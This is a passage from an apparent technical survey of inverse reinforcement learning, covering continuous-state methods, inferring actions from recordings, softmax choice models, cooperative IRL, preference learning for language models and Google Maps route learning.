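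Linear-quadratic control remains a standard topic in Gammelli and colleagues' textbook, and Sevriukov and colleagues use a linear-quadratic problem as one of their two tests. But few complete tasks fit the model. The cost of a forklift drifting across an aisle stops rising smoothly when it hits a shelf, and a walking robot's motion changes abruptly when its foot touches the ground. Levine and Koltun add that a quadratic cost learned around one path doesn't readily apply to other states, which had limited inverse methods that learn such costs to tasks that are linear-quadratic.

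### Learning from locally good behaviour

Levine and Koltun's method uses a quadratic approximation only near the demonstrations. But it learns either weights on features or a nonlinear function of the features, so the learned reward also applies away from the demonstrations.

In the maximum-entropy model, the learner has to plan only to compute the sum over every possible series of actions. Levine and Koltun replace the total reward in that sum with the quadratic function that best matches it around the demonstration. The sum then has a simple formula, and the log-probability of the demonstration becomes approximately

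$$\tfrac12\,g^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log\det(-H)-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi,$$

where n is the number of action values in the demonstration, g contains the slopes of the total reward with respect to each of them, and H contains the curvatures. At a peak of the reward the slopes are zero and the curvatures are negative. The first term therefore lowers the score of any reward under which the expert could have done better by changing its actions slightly. The second raises the score of rewards under which slight changes would have done a lot of damage.

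With a single action, the formula measures how careful the expert is. Suppose the reward for steering y metres from the centre of a lane is −hy²/2, where h is the curvature. The log-probability is then −hy²/2 + (log h)/2 minus a constant, which is highest when h = 1/y². A driver who is typically 10 centimetres off gets a curvature of 100, and one who is typically half a metre off gets 4.

Levine and Koltun's method does not use a table of states. A demonstration with 100 steps and seven torques per step has 700 action values, and solving the equations takes about 700³, or 343 million, operations. If the learner also treats the motion as linear near the demonstration, the number of operations grows only in proportion to the number of steps. In their tests, processing time rose moderately as they added links to the arm, and the quality of the learned reward barely changed.

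The approximation also requires only that the demonstration be locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it. Levine and Koltun's example is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. In a simple navigation task, they tested their method and earlier ones on demonstrations that were only locally optimal. Their method learned a reward that led to the right behaviour, but the earlier methods didn't, however many demonstrations they received.

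They then recorded people driving a simulated car in three styles. The aggressive drivers averaged 158.2 kilometres an hour in demonstrations held out from training, and driving based on the learned reward averaged 158.1. The match was worse for tailgating, where the human drivers averaged 115.3 and driving based on the learned reward averaged 97.5. A grid couldn't have handled this simulator because its state includes the car's position, orientation and velocities.

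The method can't learn from choices between distant alternatives. A forklift driver who takes an eight-move detour to avoid a crowded crossing reveals a strong dislike of crossings, but a local method leaves out that comparison because no small change in steering turns the detour into the direct route. If the driver did choose the best route, the most informative part of the demonstration is lost. The method also needs features that change smoothly. A penalty that applies only on contact with a wall, for example, provides no gradient until the forklift touches the wall. As Levine and Koltun formulated it, the method also requires that the outcome of each action be certain.

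*Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) replaces the quadratic approximation with sampling. It generates alternative action sequences by repeatedly moving them towards lower cost and adding noise. The learned cost function can be a weighted sum of features or a neural network. Tests include driving with one vehicle and with several. The method still assumes that the learner knows exactly how each action changes the state.

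### Inferring values before rewards

Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Emanuel Todorov found another way to avoid planning for each guess. Their 2010 method, which Levine and Koltun used for comparison, relies on linearly solvable MDPs. In these models, a system left alone moves from state s to state s′ with probability p(s′|s). Instead of choosing from a list of actions, the agent chooses new probabilities for the same next states. It pays a cost equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the new probabilities differ from the old. The best probabilities π and the values V then satisfy

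$$\pi(s'\mid s)\propto p(s'\mid s)\,e^{V(s')},\qquad e^{V(s)}=e^{r(s)}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s)\,e^{V(s')}.$$

The second equation is linear in the quantities eⱽ, which gives the models their name and makes planning a matter of linear algebra.

IRL benefits mainly from the first equation. Suppose a forklift left alone would enter the left and right aisles equally often, but with a driver it goes left 80% of the time. The left aisle's eⱽ must then be four times the right aisle's, so the left aisle's value is higher by log 4, or about 1.39. A learner can estimate values from behaviour this way and then use the second equation to work out the reward, without having to plan.

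The learner now needs features that describe values, which Levine and Koltun point out are harder to design than reward features and don't carry over to other settings. The reward for delivering a pallet may be the same in every warehouse, but the value of standing in a particular aisle depends on how far it is from the dock. In their tests, the method generalized poorly to states outside the demonstrations. Its processing time also grew exponentially with the number of links in the arm, because it still divided the actions into bins.

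The model also lets the agent make an unlikely outcome certain by accepting a penalty. For a one-in-a-million outcome, the penalty is log 1,000,000, or about 13.8 points, so an agent would accept it for a prize worth 20. This is sensible if the agent can control the outcome, as with an unusual turn of the steering wheel, but not if the outcome depends on chance, as with a winning lottery ticket.

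### Guarantees without a grid

None of these methods for continuous states has a proof that the learned reward is correct when the learner doesn't know the transitions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021) presented what they believe is the first algorithm with such a proof. In its basic form, the state is a single number between −1 and 1 and the set of actions is finite. The learner knows the expert's whole policy and can sample what each action does from any state.

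The algorithm represents the transition probabilities as a combination of k standard curves, such as sines and cosines. Smooth functions need few curves, so the algorithm relies on smoothness instead of a small number of states. It estimates the k² coefficients from samples, then uses linear programming to find a reward that makes the expert's action better than the others at a set of evenly spaced points. Smoothness also limits how much the action's advantage can change between these points. For example, if the advantage is at least 0.04 at every point and changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, and every state is within 0.05 of a point, then the advantage is at least 0.015 everywhere.

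To keep the error in the coefficients below 2ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm needs

$$n\ge\frac{8k^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2k^2}{\delta}$$

samples for each action, provided that the omitted waves contribute an error of at most ε. With 15 waves, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 1.6 million. If a second dimension also needs 15 waves, there are 225 combinations and the number rises to about 590 million. With three dimensions it is about 180 billion. Dexter and colleagues consider this exponential growth unlikely to be avoidable in general, because finite state spaces have the same problem.

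The theorem also requires the absolute values of the coefficients in each row of the table to add up to less than 1/(2γ). Because probabilities sum to one, the usual sets of waves or polynomials force one coefficient to equal 1. The guarantee then covers only discount factors below 0.5, where a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its full value. Dexter and colleagues ran their main experiment with γ = 0.7 and a largest row sum of 1.45, about twice the limit. The failure rate still fell with more samples as their formula predicts, so a weaker condition may be enough. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) continues the search for guarantees of this kind.

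For states with many dimensions, Dexter and colleagues also assume that the dimensions can be divided into groups of at most q that change independently of each other. The learner can then solve a small IRL problem for each group and add up the rewards. Computation grows exponentially with q but linearly with the number of groups.

Robot arms violate the assumption that parts of the state move independently, since swinging the shoulder also moves the elbow. Even when the parts do move independently, preferences may still depend on how they combine. A forklift's speed and fork height can change separately, but driving fast is reasonable with the forks down and dangerous with them raised, so a reward for speed plus a reward for height cannot express this preference.

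## Assumptions about actions

IRL algorithms usually start from a list of pairs, each containing a state and the action the expert took there. Their designers often don't specify how to produce this list from raw data, such as camera footage of warehouse drivers, or how the learner knows what else the drivers could have done. Both are obvious on the 5-by-5 grid, but other settings require assumptions about them, and a wrong assumption can distort the inferred reward without causing any visible failure.

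Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, point out that an observer who wrongly believes an agent could have taken some action may conclude that the agent strongly prefers not to take it. Suppose a gate in the warehouse would save drivers five moves at 1 point each, but it is locked and the learner treats it as open. Under the noisy-choice model of maximum-entropy IRL, a driver with no objection to the gate would use it on more than 99% of trips. If none of 50 recorded trips goes through the gate, the learner infers with 95% confidence that drivers dislike it by at least 7.8 points. After 5,000 such trips, the figure is 12.4, so more data strengthens the false conclusion.

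### Reading actions from a recording

Some recordings already contain the actions. A car can log every signal to its steering and brakes, and a website can log every click. Steinhardt and Evans contrast these with a film of two pilots in a cockpit, where an action may be a nod or a slight nudge of the controls and the footage may jump forward in time. Someone has to build a classifier that turns frames into actions, and must decide what counts as an action. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex and the classifier labels the blow as a choice, the IRL algorithm treats it as evidence about the pilot's values. The algorithm can't correct the label, because it never observes the mental processes that would show whether the blow was deliberate.

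*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) shows that its method works from the visited states alone, without action labels, if the reward depends only on the state. The learner still needs a simulator or a model of where actions lead, because it has to plan. A state-only reward also can't represent preferences about the actions themselves, such as a driver's dislike of turning a heavy steering wheel.

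Other methods estimate the missing actions. In behaviour cloning from observation, as described in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026), a robot first moves around and records its own states and actions. It uses this record to train an inverse dynamics model, which predicts an action from two consecutive states. It then applies the model to the demonstration and learns to copy the estimated actions. According to the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025), working from states also helps when the demonstrator and the learner have different bodies, since the learner doesn't have to reproduce the demonstrator's actions. But *Value from Observations* (2025) notes that the learner needs a second set of data that includes actions, and that the quality and range of these data affect how well it can perform. For example, a model trained only on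 dry floors may misjudge how a driver steered during a skid on a wet one.

Most videos on the internet have no action labels. Latent action models compress the change between one frame and the next into a short code and treat the code as the action. A much smaller labelled data set then links the codes to real actions (*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, 2025). This works if the action is the main thing that changes. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) argues that the codes match the true actions in clean simulated scenes, but may not when the background moves or the camera shakes. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified linear version and relates it to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most. So if passing traffic changes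 more of the picture than a driver's hands do, a short code may describe the traffic. *Segment to Focus* (2026) tries to fix this without using action labels in the first stage of training, though the standard pipeline it describes still uses some labelled recordings at the end.

### One film, several explanations

No classifier can solve the problem in every case. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a film of a television whose channel occasionally changes. The television may be faulty, or someone off screen may have a remote control, and either would produce the same film. Schur proves that observations of a single person don't, in general, determine what the actions were, how often the person took each one or what each one did.

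Watching several people can help. Suppose the channel changes in 10% of minutes when one person is watching and in 50% when another is. If the television is the same, the difference must come from what the viewers do. In symbols,

$$p(o'\mid o,e)=\sum_a p(o'\mid o,a)\,\pi_e(a\mid o),$$

where o and o′ are consecutive observations, e is the person and a is the hidden action. The observer can measure the left-hand side. Schur proves that if people's policies differ enough, this determines everything on the right except the names of the actions, which a few labelled examples can supply. The observer has to know the number of actions in advance, and actions with identical effects remain indistinguishable.

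The condition on people's policies is demanding. Suppose the channel changes in 10% of minutes when one viewer is watching and in 50% when another is. The television may work properly, with the two viewers pressing a reliable remote in 10% and 50% of minutes. Or it may be faulty and change channel by itself in 10% of minutes, while the first viewer never presses the remote and the second presses it every minute but changes the channel only half the time. Schur's method picks the faulty television, because it picks the explanation in which the actions differ least in their effects. When a situation offers two actions, the method's guarantee holds only if some people always take one and others always take the other. The condition is looser for three or more actions, but for each action there must still be some people who never take it in that situation.

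### Noisy choice

Even with a perfect record of actions, the learner needs a rule that connects actions to rewards. Assuming that every action is optimal is a poor rule, as the courier's one exception showed. Rawat and Rust add that an optimal policy normally picks a single action in each state, while people in apparently identical situations pick different ones.

The usual replacement is the noisy-choice rule of maximum-entropy IRL, which makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

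$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

As in Baker and colleagues' model, β controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. Many researchers call this rule Boltzmann rationality, or softmax.

Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In dynamic discrete choice models, each action's reward includes a random shock that the agent can see and the observer can't. For instance, a driver may know that someone has left a pallet in the left aisle. The driver always takes the best action given the shocks and only appears to choose at random. If each action's shock is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the softmax formula gives the exact probability that an action is best.

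Rawat and Rust acknowledge that this choice of distribution is restrictive. Economists use it because it gives simple formulas, whereas normally distributed shocks would require a numerical approximation for each probability. The standard model also assumes that today's shock doesn't help predict tomorrow's, an assumption that fails if the pallet stays in the aisle all week.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a third justification for the softmax rule, based on a person who settles for an option that is good enough. If the person accepts an average reward ε below the best, the softmax rule is the most random way of choosing with that average. Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same argument. With two options worth 1 and 0 and ε = 0.1, the person takes the better one 90% of the time, which corresponds to β = 2.2.

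Whatever its justification, the rule makes rewards much easier to fit. The likelihood of the whole record is a smooth function of the reward, so the learner can improve its guess by following the slope. As in linearly solvable MDPs, the learner can also turn frequencies into values, because

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=\beta\,\bigl(Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')\bigr).$$

With β = 1, a driver who takes the left aisle on 90 of 100 trips must value it about 2.2 points more than the right aisle, with a 95% range of roughly 1.5 to 2.9.

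In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller used this relation to avoid planning for every guess at the reward. Their method estimates the choice probabilities directly from the data and holds them fixed while it fits the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of K features, the learner solves K + 1 systems of linear equations once, before it fits the weights. For three features and 2,000 states, each system takes about 2,000³, or 8 billion, operations, so a computer that does a billion per second needs about half a minute for all four. However, the estimated probabilities are noisy in states that drivers rarely visit. Rawat and Rust report that the method uses data less efficiently than one that plans for each guess.

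### What the rule leaves undetermined

The formula for the ratio involves only differences between actions in the same state, which is why Cao and colleagues count 25 free numbers for the grid. Economists often remove this freedom by assuming they know the reward of one action in every state, such as zero for standing still. The learner then gets a unique answer, but Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but may mispredict behaviour under new conditions.

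van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that some questions don't require a unique reward. The logarithm of the expert's policy can itself serve as a reward. It differs from the true reward only by terms that cancel along any route, so it gives the right difference in value between any two policies in the same environment. The cancellation still works if the owner takes an option away and the drivers plan again with the options that remain. A learner could therefore predict the effect of a ban on left turns without knowing the drivers' true reward. If new tyres changed how far each move carried a forklift, the terms would no longer cancel and the prediction could be wrong.

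Predictions about a ban still depend on the softmax rule. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that this rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Suppose drivers use a crowded crossing on 20% of trips and two similar detours on 40% each. If one detour closes, the rule keeps the ratio between the other two routes fixed, so the crossing's predicted share rises to a third. But drivers who took that detour to avoid the crossing would probably switch to the other detour.

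### Copies of an action

The same property makes predictions depend on how the engineer lists the actions. If two routes, left and right, are equally good, the softmax rule gives each a probability of 1/2. If the engineer instead lists the right-hand route as two routes that differ by a few centimetres, there are three equally good options and the probability of going left falls to 1/3, although nothing in the warehouse has changed.

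The error arises because, in the economists' account, each copy receives its own independent shock, which gives the right-hand side two chances at a favorable value. In reality, a pallet blocking one copy would also block the other. If both copies always had the same shock, the probability of going left would stay at 1/2.

Copies also distort inference. If a driver goes left half the time and the learner lists three routes, one left and two right, it infers that the left route is better by log 2, or about 0.69 points with β = 1. The error can grow with the length of a route. Suppose the forklifts' computers record ten equally good speed settings in one aisle and two in another. Over five moves, there are 100,000 possible sequences in the first aisle and 32 in the second. If drivers use both aisles equally often, the learner infers that they prefer the second by about 8 points.

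*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) tested how people respond to near-copies of an option. Participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same grid with two more good paths on the right. The softmax rule predicts that the share going left will fall to 23%, but it was 41%.

Their alternative model, LESS, divides each path's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many similar paths there are. Three similar paths on the right then count as one, and the predicted share stays at 47.5%. The result did not differ from this prediction by a statistically significant amount. But only 37 people saw the extra paths, so the data are consistent with any true share from about 25% to 56%. The data are evidence against the softmax prediction, but they don't show that adding similar paths has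 no effect.

LESS also needs a definition of similarity. In this experiment, Bobu and colleagues treated the three right-hand paths as similar to one another and different from the left-hand one. If the model had compared paths only by length and by whether they touched the obstacle, all four good paths would have counted as identical, and the predicted share going left would again have been 23%. An engineer who uses LESS doesn't have to list the actions at the right level of detail, but does have to decide which differences matter to the expert.

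### When several agents act together

When one planner controls several agents, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten forklifts with four moves each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint moves at every step. The number can grow even faster in cooperative IRL, where a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a person and a robot cooking together. The person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup and can't tell the robot which. Earlier work had turned this two-player problem into a problem for one imaginary coordinator, who directs both players but doesn't know which meal the person wants. The coordinator can't simply tell the person to add tomatoes. It has to issue a rule, such as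 "add bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". If the person has $A_H$ actions, the robot has $A_R$ and there are K possible rewards, the coordinator chooses among

$$A_H^{\,K}\times A_R$$

joint actions at each step. Five human actions and ten possible rewards give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, rules. If the robot also has five actions, there are about 49 million joint actions.

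Malik and colleagues avoid searching the rules by using the fact that the person knows the reward. Each plan the planner evaluates for the robot already specifies how the robot will respond to each thing the person might do, so the planner can work out the person's best action separately for each possible reward. Her best action if she wants soup does not depend on her best action if she wants a sandwich. For ten rewards and five actions, this takes 50 comparisons for each plan and situation instead of a search through 9.8 million rules. Malik and colleagues proved that the result is still optimal.

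In a kitchen problem with two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. The standard method ran out of memory with four or more recipes, while the new one solved a problem with six in 0.3 seconds.

Planning for the robot still takes a lot of computation because its plan needs a response to every human action. If there are 100 ways to continue after each of five human actions, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, plans for each first move. This explains why adding ingredients, which gives both the human and the robot more actions, slowed the exact methods much more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds, while the standard one hadn't finished after two hours.

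The new method also works if the person chooses noisily, as long as the probability of each action depends on its value. The planner then averages over the person's likely actions instead of assuming the best one. But the value of each action depends on how the robot will respond, so the person acts partly to teach it. In one solution, a person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits a turn, because adding an ingredient that both recipes use might mislead the robot.

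The benefit depends on people behaving this way. In simulations with four recipes, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the person taught the robot. When she acted as if she were alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she was not. Kosoy doubted that people could adapt to a learner in this way. In a pilot study with real people, Malik and colleagues found some encouraging signs, which they describe as very preliminary.

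### One token or one answer

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers often train them on human comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. To learn a reward from these choices, developers can treat either each token or the whole answer as a single action.

If each token is an action, the state is the text so far, and an action adds one token to the end. The learner knows where every action leads, so it needs no environment data. This advantage disappears if the model searches the web or talks to a user, because part of the text then comes from outside the model. But even a 200-token answer has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. If the reward comes only at the end, finding a good answer can be like opening the lock with the 20 button presses.

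If the whole answer is one action, there is nothing to plan, just as with the courier's deliveries. But the softmax formula would then require a sum over 10¹⁰⁰⁰ actions. Human comparisons avoid this sum because the person chooses between only two answers:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}.$$

In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used a similar cancellation in a method called direct preference optimization. Developers usually want a model that earns a high reward without straying far from the pretrained model. If λ sets the penalty for straying, the best such model gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability

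$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the pretrained model. The reward of an answer is therefore λ times the logarithm of π/π_ref, plus a number that depends only on the prompt. That number cancels when a person compares two answers to the same prompt, so developers can fit the new model directly to the comparisons without a separate planning step.

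This formula also reduces the problem of copies. If the pretrained model divides its probability for an answer among 100 equally good wordings, their combined probability after training is the same as if the answer had only one wording.

When developers treat the whole answer as one action, they can't tell from a comparison which part of the answer was at fault. A person may reject a 200-token solution because of one wrong digit. Treating each token as an action doesn't solve this by itself. A reward of 1 for the first token and 0 for the second gives the same total as 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so comparisons of finished answers can't distinguish the two reward assignments. To learn rewards for individual tokens, developers need extra information, such as comparisons between two continuations of the same unfinished answer.

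### Large gaps in reward

When one answer is much better than the other, comparisons give a learner little information about the size of the gap in reward. If the gap is 10, people pick the worse answer about once in 22,000 comparisons. To estimate that gap to within 1 point with 95% confidence, a learner would need about 85,000 comparisons, and this number grows exponentially with the gap.

*Avoiding exp(Rmax) Scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Mingyu Chen et al., 2025) notes that guarantees for existing methods that collect comparisons as they learn had this exponential growth, and gives an algorithm whose data requirement grows only polynomially with the range of rewards. A calculation shows why this is possible in principle. If nine intermediate answers divide the gap of 10 into steps of 1, people pick the worse answer of each neighbouring pair 27% of the time. About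 200 comparisons per pair, or 2,000 in total, then measure the whole gap as accurately as the 85,000 direct ones. A learner that only has to find the best answer needs even fewer, since it doesn't have to determine whether the gap is 10 or 11.

A good pretrained model can also remove much of the need to search. If rewards span a range R, the formula for the best model implies that training can multiply the probability of any answer by at most $e^{R/\lambda}$, which is 148 when R/λ = 5. An answer that the best model gives half the time must then have a probability of at least 0.3% under the pretrained model, and 1,000 samples from the pretrained model will include it about 97% of the time. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Di Wu, Chengshuai Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the form of the best model to prove that a learner can follow its current best estimate without deliberately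 exploring. But the guarantee weakens as R/λ grows. At R/λ = 20, the factor is 485 million, and the pretrained model might almost never produce the best answer.

Dylan Foster, Zakaria Mhammedi and Dhruv Rohatgi studied this limit in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025). They define a pretrained model's coverage as its chance of producing near-optimal answers. For the class of models they analyse, poor coverage doesn't necessarily mean a learner needs more data, but it sets a minimum computing time for any method that uses the pretrained model by sampling from it. They also give an algorithm that is fast when coverage is good.

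Under further assumptions, they showed that a learner that explores in several steps can rely on coverage of single tokens, which is much easier to achieve than coverage of whole answers. Suppose an answer depends on 20 key tokens, and the pretrained model gets each one right half the time. A complete sample is right about once in a million tries. If the learner can check each key token before moving on, it needs about 40 tries. The lock is easy to open for the same reason when every correct press earns a point.

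## Learning route preferences in Google Maps

Driving across a city also involves a long series of choices, but a learner with a road map knows where every turn leads. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed their method to learn what Pittsburgh taxi drivers valued in a route. Fifteen years later, researchers at Google applied the same approach to a map of the world.

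### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues used GPS data from 25 taxi drivers, who drove over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks, or about 13,000 trips. The states are the 300,000 road segments around Pittsburgh, and the actions are the 900,000 turns from one segment to the next. The reward is a weighted sum of 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. Each trip has its own destination, where the costs stop, so each is a different MDP. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the weights are the same for all trips, so every trip helps to estimate them.

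The model was trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the rest. On 53.0% of the test trips, the model's most likely route shared at least 90% of its distance with the driver's. A model that always chose the fastest route met that threshold on 43.1%.

A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), also gave each segment its own cost to account for anything the features missed. Adding traffic reports and the time of day raised the match rate to 61.0%. The paper also shows how much knowing the destination helps. When the model had to infer the destination from the first tenth of a trip, its prediction was off by 6.7 kilometres on average, and after nine tenths it was still off by 3.3.

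### Why planning on roads is manageable

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) aimed to infer drivers' preferences from the routes they took over a network of 200 million road segments. Each segment leads to only a few others, so a planning sweep over the whole network is quick. If each segment had three exits, a sweep would take about 600 million operations, or 0.6 seconds at a billion operations per second.

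The moves are also deterministic, so the learner doesn't need to experiment to learn where they lead. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, quickly finds the best route to the destination from every segment. The destination is known too, so the learner avoids the combinations of simultaneous goals that made Blokpoel's problem NP-hard.

Google also had a good first guess at the reward, which was predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The learner starts from this baseline and adjusts it, so it rarely needs to plan for absurd rewards, such as a bonus for using one arbitrary street.

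Storing a learned reward takes far less space than storing a learned policy. A reward table for 200 million segments with three exits each has 600 million entries. A policy table repeats those entries for every destination, for a total of 1.2 × 10¹⁷. Google can compute the rewards once, store them and run a fast graph search for each request.

These features alone don't make the problem tractable. The average car trip in the data crosses about 100 segments, and the original maximum-entropy method needs at least one sweep of the whole network per segment to carry information back from the destination. A hundred sweeps for each of 110 million trips would take about 200 years at a billion operations per second.

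### Shrinking the network

The software stores the network as a table with a row for each segment and enough columns for the segment with the most exits, so much of the table is padding. Barnes and colleagues split segments with many exits. For example, a segment with five exits can become one with three, where the third leads to an extra node with the remaining three. Every route keeps its total reward, so they call this step lossless. (With a limited planning horizon, the extra node uses up a step, which can slightly change the modelled choices.)

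They also merge any segment that has only one exit with the segment after it, because the driver has no choice there. The merged segment's features are the sum of the original segments' features. Merging preserves the total reward exactly if the reward is linear in the features, but only approximately if it is a neural network. For example, if the penalty is the square of a segment's length in kilometres, two one-kilometre segments have a total penalty of 2, but the merged segment has a penalty of 4.

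Dividing the world into regions, each with its own reward model, shrinks each planning problem more than any other step. Each trip belongs to exactly one region, and the regions' models train in parallel. This is an approximation, because a region's model can't learn from trips elsewhere. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) explains that a region can't be smaller than a metropolitan area, because the learner has to consider all the reasonable routes between a trip's origin and destination.

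### Starting closer to the answer

In the maximum-entropy model, the value of a segment is the logarithm of a sum over every route from there to the destination, with each route contributing e raised to its total reward. The original method starts with a sum of 1 at the destination and 0 everywhere else. MaxEnt++, an improved version, starts each segment's value at the reward of its best route, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds. If a segment has two routes with rewards of −1 and −3, its true value is about −0.87. MaxEnt++ starts at −1, while the original method starts at minus infinity.

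The idea comes from a connection to eigenvectors. Each planning sweep multiplies the current list of sums by a matrix that contains e raised to the reward of each turn. Repeating this multiplication is called power iteration, a standard way to find the matrix's dominant eigenvector, which here is the list of sums the planner wants. A better starting list reduces the number of multiplications without changing the answer, so this technique is exact.

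The sum can also be infinite, because although longer routes have lower rewards, there are more of them, including routes with loops. In a large network where every segment has three exits, each extra segment triples the number of routes, so the sum is finite only if each segment's reward is below −log 3, or about −1.1. Barnes and colleagues prove a general version of this condition using the matrix's largest eigenvalue. In training, the error jumped when rewards came too close to zero, and they controlled this by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules.

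### Receding Horizon Inverse Planning

Maximum-entropy IRL considers every route, which is expensive. Older methods that consider only the best route are cheap but cope badly with noisy behaviour. Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP) considers all the options for the next H steps and only the best route after that. For each recorded trip, it does the following:

1. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the best route to the destination from every segment under the current reward.
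2. Starting from those values, it makes H sweeps with the soft maximum from maximum-entropy IRL. This produces a stochastic policy for the next H steps.
3. From each segment on the driver's route, it predicts a continuation by following the stochastic policy for H steps and the best route from there to the destination.
4. It compares this continuation with one that begins with the driver's actual turn and then follows the model. It raises the reward for features that are more common in the second and lowers it for those more common in the first.

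An example from Ziebart and colleagues shows how H affects the model's predictions. Three equally good routes lead to a destination. One leaves by the left exit, while the other two leave by the right exit and separate one segment later. With H = 1, the model scores each exit by the best route beyond it, so each exit gets a probability of 1/2. With H = 2, the model counts both routes on the right, so that exit gets 2/3, as it would under full maximum-entropy IRL.

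Three older algorithms are special cases of RHIP. With an unlimited horizon H, it becomes maximum-entropy IRL. With H = 1, it becomes a version of Bayesian IRL that scores each action by the best route after it. With H = 0, it becomes maximum margin planning, which adjusts the current reward so that the driver's route must score higher than other routes by a margin, then compares the driver's route with the single best route under the adjusted reward.

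The table gives the gains that Barnes and colleagues measured in their test areas.

| Technique | Exact or approximate | Gain in training speed |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting segments with many exits | Exact for route totals | 10% |
| Splitting and merging together | Approximate for nonlinear rewards | 2.7 times as fast |
| Better starting values | Exact | 16% |
| Limiting the horizon to 10 steps | A different model of the driver | 70% over maximum-entropy IRL |
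| Separate regions | Approximate | Not measured separately |

Arnoldi iteration, a more sophisticated way to find eigenvectors, didn't help. It was numerically unstable because the sums shrink exponentially with distance from the destination. If each segment has a reward of −1, a route of 100 segments contributes about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The method was accurate for the large values near the destination but got the tiny ones wrong, sometimes making them negative.

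Solving equations directly instead of sweeping was also disappointing. Transport economists use a model called recursive logit, which *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) describes as equivalent to Ziebart's. These economists find the model's values by solving a system of linear equations, according to *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022). Barnes and colleagues tried a direct solution for the part of the calculation that predicts how often the model's routes include each segment. It was faster on networks of up to about 10,000 nodes but not on larger ones.

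They also rejected the easiest way to make the problem smaller, learning to rank the five or so routes that Google Maps already suggests, because the driver's actual route often isn't among them.

### How much the routes improved

The training set contains 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation, and the test set contains another 10 million. The two sets cover different dates within the same two-week period. The researchers removed trips with loops, poor GPS data or unusual length.

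They compared three kinds of reward: a linear one with 3,900 parameters, a neural network with 144,000, and one with 360 million worldwide, each adjusting the reward for a single turn from one road segment to the next. The most complex model adds the last two together. The table shows how often the best route under each learned reward exactly matched the driver's route in nine metropolitan areas. For comparison, the fastest route matched 40.3% of car trips, and Google's baseline with penalties matched 42.7%.

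| Method | Linear reward | Richest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The richer reward adds almost five percentage points to RHIP's result, while RHIP's lead over maximum-entropy IRL is only 0.23 points. Barnes and colleagues call that lead statistically significant, as well as a lead of 0.18 points for mopeds and other two-wheelers. But the p-values are 0.051 and 0.122, so neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05, though the researchers consider these estimates conservative. A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes, which they suggest is because people plan nearby turns in detail and approximate the rest. The differences in accuracy are too small to be good evidence for that explanation, but the gain in speed is much clearer.

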